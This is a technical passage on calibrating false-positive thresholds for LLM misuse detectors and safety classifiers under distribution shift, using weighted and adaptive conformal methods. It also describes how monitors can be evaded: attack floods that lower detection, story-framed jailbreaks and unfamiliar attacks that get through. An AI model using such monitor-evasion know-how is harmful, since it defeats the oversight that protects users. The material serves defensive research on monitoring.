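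Misuse detectors usually have much lower targets, and the 0.99 weights don't work for targets of 1% or lower. The calibration weights add up to less than 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99 however long the log is, so the new prompt always has more than 1% of the total weight. The calibration prompts therefore have less than 99%, which is too little to give a finite threshold at these targets. Without a finite threshold, the detector would flag nothing.

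A slower decay avoids this but gives less protection against drift. The threshold is finite only if ρ is above 1 − α, so a 0.1% target requires ρ above 0.999. The limit on the excess is then more than 2,000ε. An excess of 0.1 percentage points would already double the FPR, and the limit stays within that only if the score distribution moves by less than 0.0005 per 1,000 prompts, a hundredth of the movement in the earlier calculation. The actual excess may be much smaller, but the operator has no guarantee of that.

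### Weighting prompts by how common they have become

Age is only a rough guide to how well a prompt represents current traffic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that the exact guarantee returns if each prompt's weight is its likelihood ratio:

w(x) = (probability of x among current benign prompts) / (probability of x among calibration prompts).

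In the fiction example, instructions have weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and fiction prompts have weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 900 instructions then have a total weight of 500, as do the 100 fiction prompts, which matches the half-and-half mix of current traffic.

The rule is easiest to state as a weighted p-value:

p(x) = [w(x) + total weight of calibration prompts scoring at least as high as x] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration prompts].

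The detector flags x if p(x) is α or less. With equal weights, p(x) is the ordinary conformal p-value, (k + 1)/(n + 1). Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change p(x), so the operator needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor.

The calibration prompts and the new prompt are no longer exchangeable, but they are what Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeable. This means that their joint probability is a product of one weight factor per prompt and a function that does not depend on their order. Here the calibration prompts have a weight factor of 1 and the new prompt has w(x), so

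joint probability = w(xₙ₊₁) × g(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁),

where g is the product of the calibration probabilities of all n + 1 prompts.

To see why this is enough, suppose someone shuffles the n + 1 prompts and hides which one is new. Under ordinary exchangeability, each prompt is the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). Now the factor g is the same whichever prompt is new, so the probability depends only on the weights:

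probability that prompt i is the new one = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)].

If the shuffled set held two instructions and one fiction prompt, the fiction prompt would be the new one with probability 5/(5 + 0.56 + 0.56), or about 82%.

The weighted p-value of a prompt is the share of the total weight held by prompts that score at least as high, including the prompt itself. Among the prompts in the shuffled set with p-values of at most α, the lowest-scoring one has a p-value that includes the weight of the whole group. The group therefore holds at most a share α of the total weight, so the new prompt belongs to it, and triggers a false flag, with probability at most α. This holds for every possible shuffled set, so it also holds on average.

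Tibshirani and colleagues tested the rule on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data so that some conditions became more common by a known ratio. With a target error rate of 10%, the ordinary method had an average error rate of 17.8% over 5,000 random splits. Weighting by the known ratio reduced it to 9.2%.

### A threshold that depends on the prompt

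The new prompt's weight appears in its own p-value, so the threshold depends on the kind of prompt. With a 1% target in the fiction example, the detector flags an instruction if the calibration prompts scoring at least as high have a total weight of at most 9.45. The limit is 5.05 for a fiction prompt, which may therefore need a higher score than an instruction before the detector flags it.

With a 0.1% target, the detector can never flag a fiction prompt, because even one that scores above all 1,000 calibration prompts has a p-value of 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. An instruction that scores above every calibration prompt has a p-value of 0.06%, so the detector flags it. A jailbreak written as a story would have the same weight as a harmless story, so it would pass whatever its score.

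More calibration prompts solve this problem. If the calibration weights add up to about n, a prompt of weight w can be flagged only when n is at least w(1/α − 1). At the old mix, flagging a fiction prompt at a 0.1% target requires about 4,995 calibration prompts, five times the 999 required under the unweighted rule.

If an operator leaves the new prompt's weight out of the formula, all prompts get the same finite threshold, but the finite-sample guarantee no longer holds. This omission is the weighted version of dropping the "+1" from the ordinary rule.

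Large weights can make the rule too cautious even when the threshold is finite. The ordinary rule limits this effect to 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the weighted rule has no such general limit, because a single prompt can hold a large share of the weight. In the example, each fiction prompt holds about 0.5% of the total weight, half of a 1% target.

### Why a frozen probe fits the theory

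Covariate shift means the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the input does not. This is a strong assumption in ordinary prediction problems. For example, if a model predicts hospital costs from a patient's age and diagnosis, a rise in prices violates the assumption because the same patient now costs more to treat.

When a misuse detector is calibrated only on benign prompts, the outcome is its score. A frozen probe on an unchanged language model always gives the same prompt the same score, so any change in the benign prompts is covariate shift, whether users switch topics, write longer prompts or move to another language. Text that the operator adds before the user's message also affects the hidden states, so it must count as part of the prompt.

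This argument does not cover model updates, because an update changes the score a given prompt receives. After an update, the operator has to rescore the stored prompts before reweighting them.

The operator still has to know the likelihood ratio. The ratio must also be finite, which means that every prompt that can occur in current traffic must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. If all the calibration prompts are in English and users begin writing in Japanese, no weighting of the English prompts can represent the Japanese ones.

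Public prompt collections may fail this requirement badly. In *Confidently Wrong*, sources of benign text were almost perfectly separable, so hardly any of the original text resembled the new text. The old threshold may still work in such a case, but reweighting can't guarantee it.

Tibshirani and colleagues show that if the mix of known groups changes but the distribution within each group does not, a prompt's likelihood ratio is its group's share of deployment prompts divided by that group's share of calibration prompts. The operator in the example therefore needs only the shares of instructions and fiction, not the probability of any individual prompt. If the novelists also moved from fairy tales to crime thrillers, the weights of 0.56 and 5 would be wrong even though the shares were right.

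If the groups are known, the operator can also set a separate threshold for each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual input would imply a guarantee under every covariate shift, whereas weighting covers one known shift. Similarly, if one threshold keeps the FPR at 1% for instructions and another keeps it at 1% for fiction, the overall FPR is 1% for any mix of the two, so the operator doesn't have to know the mix.

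The 100 fiction prompts in the example are just enough to set a separate threshold for fiction at a 1% target. At 0.1%, the operator would need 999 fiction prompts, while the weighted calibration set of 4,995 contains about 500. Weighting requires fewer prompts from the rare group, but that group's FPR can stay above the overall target. If the detector still flagged fiction 11 times as often as instructions, an overall FPR of 1% on current traffic would mean 1.8% for fiction and 0.2% for instructions.

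### How many prompts is a weighted set worth?

A few heavily weighted prompts can dominate the threshold, so a weighted calibration set carries less information than its size suggests. A standard rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the fiction example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360. In the wing-noise test, Tibshirani and colleagues compared the weighted method with an unweighted one whose sample size equaled the weighted method's effective sample size. The two methods' error rates varied by almost the same amount from one split to the next.

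At strict targets, the rule of thumb can be too optimistic. Pournaderi derives the spread of the realised FPR for large calibration sets. When the target is small, the variance is approximately

α × (average weight of the benign prompts that the detector flags) / n.

Suppose fiction still makes up 11 of 12 false flags in the example after reweighting. The average weight of the flagged prompts is then 4.6, and the realised FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.68 percentage points around the 1% target. The rule of thumb would give 0.52 points, and 1,000 equally weighted prompts would give 0.31. The calibration set determines this threshold only as precisely as about 217 equally weighted prompts would, because most of the scores that determine it have a weight of 5.

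### The guarantee for one calibration set

The weighted guarantee, like the ordinary one, holds only on average over calibration sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) found that weighting spreads out the error rates of individual sets, leaving more of them far from the target. The paper also proves a limit on how far a single set can miss, but the limit contains an unknown constant, so an operator can't use it to set a threshold.

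Pournaderi removes the constant. Without a safety margin, the weighted threshold misses its target for about half of all calibration sets. In one simulation with 2,000 calibration points and a 5% target, it missed in 50.1% of 1,000 runs when the ratios went up to 2.3. To be confident in a single set, the operator aims for a lower rate, α − γ, and uses one threshold that leaves out the new prompt's weight. For a confidence of 1 − δ and a large calibration set, the margin is roughly

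γ ≈ √(2 log(1/δ) σ² / n),

where σ² is close to α times an average of the likelihood ratio when α is small. This average covers only the share α of current benign prompts with the highest ratios. The operator doesn't know in advance which benign prompts will score highest, so the margin allows for the worst case, in which they are also the prompts with the highest ratios.

At a 1% target, this takes a lot of data. In the fiction example, the highest ratio is 5 and applies to half of current traffic, so the average is also 5. With 1,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the full formula gives a margin of about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the target itself. Getting the margin below 1 point takes slightly more than 3,000 prompts, and getting it down to half a point takes about 12,000. These figures assume the operator knows the ratio exactly.

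Some of the extra uncertainty is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method that sets one threshold from a sufficiently large calibration set. For each such method, some score distribution makes the realised FPR miss the target by at least this bound with probability at least one in four. The bound grows with the average likelihood ratio over current traffic, so a larger shift makes accurate calibration harder for every such method.

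In the fiction example, discarding prompts at random works better than weighting them. The operator keeps all 100 fiction prompts and keeps each instruction with probability one in nine, which leaves about 200 prompts in the same half-and-half mix as current traffic. Those prompts are exchangeable with new ones, so the ordinary rules apply. By Gao's formula, 95% confidence at a 1% target requires 299 such prompts, or about 1,500 before discarding, which is half of what the weighted method needs for any usable threshold. But because the discarding is random, two operators with the same calibration set can end up with different thresholds.

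Weighting works better than discarding when only a very small group has high ratios. In Pournaderi's example, a group grows from 0.05% of the calibration data to about 1% of current cases, a ratio of 21. Discarding would keep only about one calibration point in 21. With a 5% target, the group makes up only a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so the margin depends on an average ratio of 5.2 instead of 21.

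This advantage disappears at a 1% target. The group makes up 1.05% of current cases, so it fills the entire worst 1% and the average is 21 again. Weighting has this advantage only when the group is rarer than the target FPR.

### Limiting the largest weights

An operator can clip very large ratios at a maximum value to reduce their effect. The weighted calibration set then represents a slightly different population from current traffic. Pournaderi corrects for this by subtracting from the target the total variation distance between the two populations, and then adds the usual safety margin.

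In the small-group example, clipping the ratio from 21 to 5 uses up 0.8 percentage points of the target, and clipping it to 1 uses up one point. With a 5% target, clipping can be worthwhile when data are scarce. For 95% confidence, Pournaderi's selection method sets the maximum ratio at 5 with 2,000 calibration points and at 10 with 5,000. With 20,000 points, it does not clip.

With a 1% target, clipping at 5 would leave only 0.2%, and clipping at 1 would leave almost nothing. In the fiction example, clipping the fiction weight from 5 to 2.5 makes the weighted set represent traffic that is one-third fiction instead of one-half. The distance is 0.17, far above the 1% target, so no guarantee at 1% is possible. If the detector flagged fiction 11 times as often as instructions, the actual FPR would be only about 1.4%, but the operator can't know this from the weights alone.

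The correction is at most the share of current benign prompts whose ratios exceed the maximum. If those prompts make up 0.01% of benign traffic, for example, an operator with a 0.1% target can clip with little loss.

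## Can the weights be estimated from a model's activations?

An operator can easily calculate the likelihood ratio when traffic consists of a few known groups, but most changes in benign prompts can't be described that way. Tibshirani and colleagues suggested estimating the ratio from a large set of unlabelled current inputs. For a misuse detector, the obvious inputs are the hidden states that the language model already computes. In a test on the internal states of four safety classifiers, the estimated weights were useless for three of them. Compressing those states to 32 numbers per prompt brought coverage close to its target for two of the three, on the only kind of shift where the researcher measured this. Compression doesn't solve the problem that live traffic contains attacks as well as benign prompts, and weights estimated from the mixture raise the threshold and let more attacks through.

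### From a classifier to a weight

The usual method turns the estimation into a classification problem. The operator combines n calibration prompts with m recent prompts and trains a classifier to predict which set each prompt came from. If it gives prompt x a probability p of being recent, the odds are p/(1 − p). These odds depend on how common x is in each set and on the sizes of the sets, so the operator has to correct for the sizes:

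estimated ratio = p/(1 − p) × n/m.

In the fiction example, the calibration set holds 900 instructions and 100 fiction prompts, and current traffic is half fiction. If the operator collects 500 recent prompts, 250 of each kind, the combined data contain 350 fiction prompts, of which 250 are recent. A classifier that recognises fiction therefore gives odds of 250/100 = 2.5 that a fiction prompt is recent. Multiplying by the ratio of the sample sizes, 1,000/500, gives 5, the correct weight. For instructions, the same calculation gives 250/900 × 2 ≈ 0.56.

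The factor n/m is the same for every prompt, so it cancels out of the weighted rule, but it matters if the operator clips the weights or gives the new prompt a fixed weight. Most operators would clip the weights, for example to between 0.1 and 10, so that a few overconfident predictions can't determine the threshold.

The classifier needs each prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. One option is to average the hidden states over the prompt's tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, instead use a separate embedding model, because they consider estimating the ratio from raw text infeasible. Such models typically produce 384 to 1,024 numbers per prompt. Even then, they warn, a large shift can give the new prompt a far larger weight than any calibration prompt, which makes the threshold infinite. They therefore replace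 the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight, which also gives every prompt the same threshold. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, their method came closer to its target coverage than ordinary conformal prediction did, but it still relies on the calibration weights being informative.

### Why the weights collapse

A straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, provided the points are not all on one line. Similarly, a linear classifier with d inputs can separate any division of d + 1 points into two groups, barring unlucky alignments. With 4,096 numbers per prompt, it can therefore perfectly separate 300 calibration prompts from 200 recent ones, even if all 500 came from the same source and were assigned to the two sets at random.

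When a linear boundary in the activations perfectly separates calibration prompts from recent ones, logistic regression, the standard classifier, fits the data better as its probabilities become more extreme. A penalty on large coefficients limits this but may not prevent it. Every calibration prompt gets a probability near zero of being recent, so every estimated ratio is near zero and clipping raises them all to the floor of 0.1. The weights are then equal and provide no information about how traffic has changed.

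Using the new prompt's own estimated weight makes the problem worse. If that weight is at the ceiling of 10 and the 300 calibration prompts have a total weight of 30, the new prompt holds 25% of the combined weight, and the threshold is infinite for any target below 25%. With a 1% target, the operator would need 9,900 calibration prompts before the detector could flag such a prompt.

With more prompts than dimensions, the classifier is no longer certain to separate the two sets perfectly, but it may still do so because they really are different, like the text sources in *Confidently Wrong*. Testing it on held-out prompts helps tell the two cases apart. If it does no better than chance on them, it has only memorised its training prompts. If it is nearly perfect, hardly any calibration prompts resemble current ones, and no choice of weights can correct for that.

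### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried the method on four models that label text as safe or unsafe. Two were small DeBERTa classifiers with 768-dimensional embeddings, one of which, Text-Moderation, had previously been trained to sort content into nine categories. The other two were language models, Llama Guard 3 (eight billion parameters, 4,096-dimensional embeddings) and ShieldGemma (nine billion parameters, 3,584-dimensional embeddings).

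For each classifier, Leong used 300 calibration prompts and 200 prompts from each of three shifted sources: public jailbreak collections, paraphrases of harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. The method outputs every label it can't rule out, and coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is among them. The target was 90%, and coverage before the shift ranged from 88% to 91.5%. Leong estimated the weights by logistic regression and clipped them to the range 0.1 to 10.

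The table shows coverage after the shift, first without weights and then with them. The effective sample size is in brackets.

| Classifier | Jailbreak collections | Paraphrases | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% (88) | 39.5% → 78.5% (46) | 58.5% → 60.5% (206) |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% (300) | 36.5% → 37% (300) | 90% → 90% (300) |
| Llama Guard | 54% → 56% (300) | 17.5% → 19% (300) | 63% → 73% (300) |
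| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% (300) | 19% → 19.5% (300) | 47% → 53% (300) |

For three of the four classifiers, every weight fell to the floor on every kind of shift. Because the weights were then equal, the effective sample size was 300 out of 300. A value that high is normally a good sign, since it means that no small group of prompts dominates the threshold, but the formula depends only on how unequal the weights are and gives 300 whether every weight is 1 or every weight is 0.1.

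Even 206 was a bad sign for DeBERTa, where 92.7% of the weights were at the floor and the largest was 0.82. The average weight is a better check, because a true likelihood ratio averages 1 over the calibration distribution. An average near 0.1 means either the estimate is wrong or the calibration set has almost no prompts like the current ones.

The small gains in the collapsed cases come at least partly from how the formula weights the new prompt. Leong gave it a fixed weight of 1, ten times that of each calibration prompt, which moved the threshold from the 90.3rd to the 93.0th percentile of the calibration scores. This raises coverage regardless of the data. The problem would be worse at a 1% target, where the exact rule would give an infinite threshold because the new prompt would hold 1/31 of the weight, or 3.2%.

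Leong then compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. With 32 dimensions, coverage on the jailbreak collections rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The 69.0% matches ShieldGemma's coverage without weights. Its collapsed weights had already reached 76.5%, so PCA improved on them by 13 points. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed with 128.

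The effective sample size fell to about 20 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma because the weights now varied. That can be enough for a 10% target. A 1% target requires at least 99 equally weighted prompts for a finite threshold, so an effective sample size of 20 would leave the threshold very poorly determined.

To test whether the weights could collapse without any shift, Leong randomly split embeddings from a single source into sets of 300 and 200, so the correct weight was 1 for every prompt. On Text-Moderation, the classifier assigned 94% of its training prompts to the right set, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to guessing. The effective sample size dropped to 147, and 30% of the weights were at the floor. Reducing the embeddings to eight dimensions raised the effective sample size to 277 and left no weights at the floor. Memorising alone therefore caused a partial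 collapse. The collapse was near-total only when the prompts also differed between the two sets.

DeBERTa's weights stayed nearly equal in this control, as they should, with an effective sample size of about 289. DeBERTa has the same architecture and embedding size as Text-Moderation, so a collapse is possible but not inevitable when there are more dimensions than prompts. Leong suspects that Text-Moderation's earlier training on nine categories made its embeddings easier to separate, but did not test this. The control did not include Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. For these two, the evidence that high dimensionality caused the collapse is that the collapse disappeared at 32 dimensions and returned at higher ones.

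The experiment is informative about weight estimation but does not measure false-positive rates after a shift. All the calibration prompts were benign and all the shifted prompts were harmful, so coverage measured how often the returned labels included "safe" for benign prompts before the shift and "unsafe" for harmful prompts after it. This change of labels also violates the covariate-shift assumption. Returning both labels would raise coverage without making the output more useful, but Leong did not record how often this happened. The code also left out the correction for sample sizes, which matters here because of the clipping and the fixed weight.

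The embeddings came from separate safety classifiers, while an activation probe reads the hidden states of the model that serves the user. Those hidden states often have thousands of dimensions too, so the same problem could occur, but the threshold of 32 dimensions may not apply to them. The paper is a single-author preprint whose latest version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one, including one about the identity of DeBERTa, which the earlier version described as a larger model. The collapse is easy to explain mathematically, so it is more credible than the exact coverage gains.

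### Attacks in the unlabelled traffic

A classifier trained on recent traffic estimates how common a prompt is in all of that traffic, but a false-positive guarantee needs the ratio for benign prompts only. If attacks make up a share π of traffic, the classifier is really estimating

(1 − π) × benign ratio + π × (probability of x among attacks) / (probability of x among calibration prompts).

The second term is largest for benign prompts that look like attacks, such as a student's question about how a famous breach worked. These prompts tend to have high scores, so giving them too much weight raises the threshold.

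If the weights match the calibration scores to those of all traffic, the weighted threshold flags a share α of all traffic, which means that

α = (1 − π) × FPR + π × detection rate.

Suppose benign traffic has not changed, so the correct weight for every benign prompt is 1, and the threshold is set to flag the top 1% of all traffic. If attacks make up 0.8% of traffic and outscore every benign prompt, the detector catches them all but flags only 0.2% of benign prompts. If attacks grow to 3% of traffic, they fill the whole top 1%. The detector flags no benign prompts and misses two-thirds of the attacks, although a threshold at the top 1% of benign scores would have caught them all.

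Reweighting can't reproduce this extreme case exactly, because benign calibration prompts can't represent scores that only attacks have. It can reproduce the effect when the scores overlap. Suppose the attacks' scores are distributed like those of the top 1% of benign prompts, so that the correct threshold would again catch every attack. If attacks make up 0.8% of traffic, this range holds 0.99% (benign) + 0.8% (attacks) = 1.79% of all traffic. The highest-scoring 1% of calibration prompts therefore get a weight of 1.79 instead of 1, and the threshold rises until the detector flags only 56% of the traffic in that range.

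| Attacks as a share of traffic | FPR if attacks outscore all benign prompts | Detection rate | FPR if attacks score like the top 1% of benign prompts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.20% | 100% | 0.56% | 56% |
| 3% | 0% | 33% | 0.25% | 25% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) stays within its target in all four cases. According to the formula, it can exceed α only if the detector flags attacks less often than benign prompts. Even if the detector caught no attacks, the FPR would be α/(1 − π), or 1.03% with 3% attacks. Contamination therefore lowers the detection rate, and an attacker can deliberately lower it further by sending many high-scoring prompts. Shire and Kim saw the same effect when they kept the flagged share of all traffic constant while the harmful share grew.

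Another weakness of the exact weighted rule is that the threshold for a new prompt depends on that prompt's own weight. An attack unlike anything in the calibration set gets a large weight because it looks typical of recent traffic. With 1,000 calibration prompts of average weight 1, an attack whose weight reached the ceiling of 20 would have a p-value of at least 20/1,020, or about 2%, even if it outscored every calibration prompt. A detector with a 1% target would let it through. Giving all new prompts the same weight, as Lin and colleagues do, avoids treating unfamiliar prompts more leniently than familiar ones.

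Cleaning the recent traffic by removing everything the detector flags also removes the highest-scoring benign prompts, so the threshold ends up too low. If traffic is entirely benign and unchanged, removing the top 1% and then setting the threshold to flag 1% of what remains gives an FPR of 1.99% instead of the 1% target. Repeating the procedure would raise the FPR further. A random sample checked by human reviewers avoids this bias, but the labels are expensive.

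### How much error in the weights matters

Pournaderi shows that errors in the weights bias the FPR only if they are related to the score, so the operator doesn't need the right weight for every prompt. For example, if the weights for poetry are too high and those for recipes too low, but both kinds of prompt have the same distribution of scores, the errors cancel out.

Estimated weights give the right threshold for the population they represent, which may differ from current benign traffic. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) states that the weighted threshold meets the target FPR for that population, and that the total variation distance between that population and the real one limits the additional error. Pournaderi replaces this distance with a smaller quantity, the largest difference between the two populations' FPRs at any single threshold.

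The total variation distance can be much larger than the difference in error rates. In a simulation with five input variables and a 10% target error rate, Pournaderi estimated the ratio by logistic regression from 250, 1,000 or 4,000 cases per population. The distance was between 2 and 6 percentage points, while the error rates differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points. With a more flexible estimator, the distance was 19 points and the error rates differed by 0.3 points. That estimator was still unusable for a guarantee about a single calibration set. The safety margin grows with the largest estimated ratio, which was 36 when the true value was 4, so the margin came to 20 points, twice the target error rate.

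These results are less reassuring for a misuse detector. An error of 0.2 to 0.5 points is small relative to a 10% target, but it is up to half of a 1% target and two to five times a 0.1% target. The data also had only five variables, while a hidden state has thousands, and the logistic model had the correct form for the simulated shift.

The operator can't calculate the remaining error from the estimated weights because, as Pournaderi points out, the same calibration data and weights are compatible with different current populations. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls the guarantee with an estimated ratio an open problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which deals with systems that choose their own actions, avoids the estimation by limiting how far a new system's behaviour may depart from the old one's, but a chatbot operator can't control what users send in this way.

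### Weighting on the score or on a few features

If the only errors that matter are those related to the score, the operator could estimate the ratio from the score alone. The estimator would then use a single number instead of thousands of dimensions, which makes memorising much less of a risk. With a clean sample of current benign prompts, this would give the right threshold.

But an operator who has such a sample hardly needs the old prompts. Weighting the old scores to match the new ones just reproduces the new distribution, so the operator could take the threshold directly from the new prompts. Weighting also doesn't reduce the number of new prompts needed, because only about ten of 1,000 current benign prompts score in the top 1%, and those ten provide most of the information about the ratio there. Old prompts can add precision only if the operator assumes that the ratio follows a smooth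 curve, and the data at the top of the score range are too sparse to check that assumption well.

Weighting on the score is also the option most vulnerable to contamination by attacks. The classifier cannot distinguish a high-scoring benign prompt from an attack with the same score, so with unlabelled traffic the threshold ends up flagging the top 1% of all prompts, attacks included.

Attacks share broad features such as topic, language or prompt length with many benign prompts, so they change weights based on those features less. Suppose security questions are 10% of benign prompts, and the detector flags 5% of them and 0.56% of other prompts, for an overall FPR of 1%. Benign traffic stays the same, but attacks now make up 3% of all traffic, and all of them are about security. Security prompts then make up 12.7% of traffic, so they get a weight of 1.27 instead of 1, and other prompts get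 0.97. With these weights, the old threshold appears to have an FPR of 1.12%, so the operator raises the threshold slightly. If this lowers both groups' rates in the same proportion, the true FPR falls to 0.89%. Weighting on the score could have lowered it to 0.25%, as in the earlier example.

Broad features miss any change within a group, such as novelists moving from fairy tales to crime thrillers. PCA can also lose information because it keeps the directions in which prompts vary most, which may not include the direction that the probe reads.

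With a few groups, the operator can at least allow for uncertainty in the weights. Pournaderi proves that a guarantee for a single calibration set still holds if the operator knows a lower and an upper limit for every prompt's ratio. At each candidate threshold, the operator weights prompts above it by their upper limits and prompts below it by their lower limits, then adds the usual safety margin.

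In the fiction example, suppose a reviewed sample shows only that fiction makes up between 40% and 60% of current benign traffic. Each fiction prompt then has a weight between 4 and 6, and each instruction has a weight between 0.44 and 0.67. With a 1% target, before the safety margin, exact weights would allow two of the 1,000 calibration prompts above the threshold if both were fiction. These ranges allow only one, because two could have a combined weight of 12 out of a total of 804, or 1.5%. The detector misses more attacks at this higher threshold, but the operator needs reviewed labels only to estimate the share of fiction and doesn't need a classifier trained on hidden states.

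## What does updating the threshold online guarantee?

Reweighting requires an estimate of how benign traffic has changed, which is hard to get from a model's hidden states. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) works without one. It raises the threshold whenever the detector flags a benign prompt and lowers it slightly whenever a benign prompt passes. In the long run, the average FPR converges to its target for any sequence of benign prompts. But the guarantee covers only the average, so some hours can still have far too many false positives, and even a detector whose scores are unrelated to the prompts could meet it. At targets of 1% or lower, the step size from the original experiments can also raise the threshold so far after a few false positives that the detector stops flagging anything. Newer methods limit errors over shorter periods, but their guarantees are very loose at such low targets.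 There appears to be no published test of ACI on an activation probe.

### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target rate α with a working level α_t that changes after every step. For a misuse detector, t counts benign prompts. The threshold for prompt t is set so that about a share α_t of the calibration scores lie above it, so a higher working level means a lower threshold and more flags. After each benign prompt, the level changes by the rule

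α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the detector flagged the prompt and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ is a positive number that the operator chooses, and the first level α_1 is usually α.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With a 1% target, each benign prompt that passes raises the working level by 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, and each false positive lowers it by 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00495. One false positive cancels 99 correct passes, so the level stays constant on average only if the detector flags one benign prompt in 100.

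The working level can fall below 0, where the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing, or rise above 1, where the detector flags everything. Gibbs and Candès leave out the "+1" of the exact conformal rule, so their threshold stays finite until the level is negative. With the "+1" and 1,000 calibration prompts, the threshold would be infinite at any level below about 0.1%.

The update rule requires a label saying whether each prompt was benign, including the prompts that the detector let through. We assume for now that the operator always gets this label immediately, although real operators label only a small share of their traffic. We also assume that the operator leaves attacks out of the update, though the detector still applies the current threshold to them.

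### Why the average reaches the target

The proof has two steps. The first shows that α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes α_t by less than γ. If α_t falls below 0, the detector flags nothing, so err_t is 0 and the next update raises α_t. If α_t rises above 1, the detector flags every benign prompt, and the next update lowers it.

The second step adds up the updates. After T benign prompts,

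α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of false positives),

which rearranges to

average FPR − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average FPR differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

The proof makes no assumption about the prompts, so the bound holds for every sequence, not just with high probability. The prompts can drift, depend on one another or come from someone trying to break the rule. The bound also holds regardless of how large the calibration set is or how well the probe works.

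With α and α_1 both at 1% and γ = 0.005, the bound is 199/T. It takes 199,000 benign prompts to guarantee an average within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

Most of this slack is on the side of too few false positives. The average FPR can exceed the target only if the working level ends lower than it began, and it has little room to fall from 1%. The same sum shows that the number of false positives never exceeds αT by more than

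α_1/γ + (1 − α),

which is 2.99 in this example. After about 3,000 benign prompts, the average FPR is therefore at most 0.1 points too high. It can stay too low for much longer, because the level may climb all the way to 1 in steps of 0.00005. That would take 19,800 benign prompts without a single false positive, when the target would have allowed 198.

The operator misses detections when the working level rises too slowly. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and a model update lowers them all by the same amount, so that the FPR falls from 1% to 0.05%. The working level would have to rise from 1% to about 8.7% to bring the FPR back to 1%. With γ = 0.005, this takes more than 1,500 benign prompts.

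### What goes wrong at low targets

Suppose the detector makes three false positives in a row at the start. The working level falls from 0.01 to 0.01 − 3 × 0.00495 = −0.00485. A negative level makes the threshold infinite, so the detector flags nothing, including attacks, for the next 97 benign prompts. The level then needs another 200 benign prompts without a false positive to return to 0.01.

Three false positives in a row are unlikely on stable traffic but likely soon after a shift that raises benign scores. The three don't have to be consecutive, because a few passes in between barely raise the level.

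A step size of γ = 0.005 is a problem for a 1% target because it is half the target. Gibbs and Candès used this step size with a 10% target, where one error changed the working level by less than a twentieth of its value. The table shows how the same step size behaves at lower targets, starting from a working level equal to the target.

| Target rate | Consecutive false positives that switch the detector off | Benign prompts before it can flag again | Benign prompts needed to guarantee an average within a tenth of the target |
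|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 7 | 18,100 |
| 1% | 3 | 97 | 199,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 799 | 2,008,000 |

At a 0.1% target, each false positive that occurs while the threshold is at its normal working level switches the detector off for 799 benign prompts. The long-run average would still meet the target, but only because the detector would be off much of the time.

A fixed calibration set causes a similar problem even with small steps. After the worst model update in Shire and Kim's tests, the FPR rose from about 1% to 15%. Under the same normal model, ACI would have to lower the working level to about 0.015% to bring the FPR back to 1%, and estimating that threshold takes roughly 7,000 calibration prompts. With 1,000, the highest finite threshold is the top calibration score, which would still flag 2% to 3% of benign prompts. ACI could average 1% only by alternating between that threshold and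 an infinite one, which would leave the detector off for more than half of benign prompts.

The remedy is to update the calibration scores too. Gibbs and Candès did this in their test on stock prices, computing each threshold from the most recent 1,250 trading days. A detector's operator could use the latest few thousand benign prompts, or rescore stored prompts after a model update. The correct working level then stays close to the target, and ACI only has to correct the remaining error.

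### Choosing the step size

A smaller step makes the threshold steadier but slower to adapt. Suppose that after a shift, the true FPR is five times the working level. At a level of 1%, the detector flags 5% of benign prompts, and the level that would give 1% is 0.2%. The average change per benign prompt is then

γ(α − 5α_t) = −5γ(α_t − 0.2%),

so each prompt closes a share 5γ of the remaining gap. With γ = 0.005, the gap shrinks by 2.5% per prompt and is down to 37% of its original size after about 40 benign prompts, a period called the time constant. The FPR has by then fallen from 5% to about 2.5%. With γ = 0.0001, the same improvement takes 2,000 benign prompts. Gibbs and Candès derive this exponential decline for an idealised version of the rule in which each error takes its average value.

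In practice, errors come one at a time and make the level jump around. On stable traffic the FPR equals the working level, and as long as the level rarely goes below zero, its standard deviation is about

√(γα(1 − α)/2).

The next table compares three step sizes at a target false positive rate of 1%. Extra false positives are the average number beyond what the target rate allows that the detector makes while it adjusts to the fivefold shift.

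| Step size γ | Time constant after the shift | Extra false positives | Standard deviation of the FPR on stable traffic |
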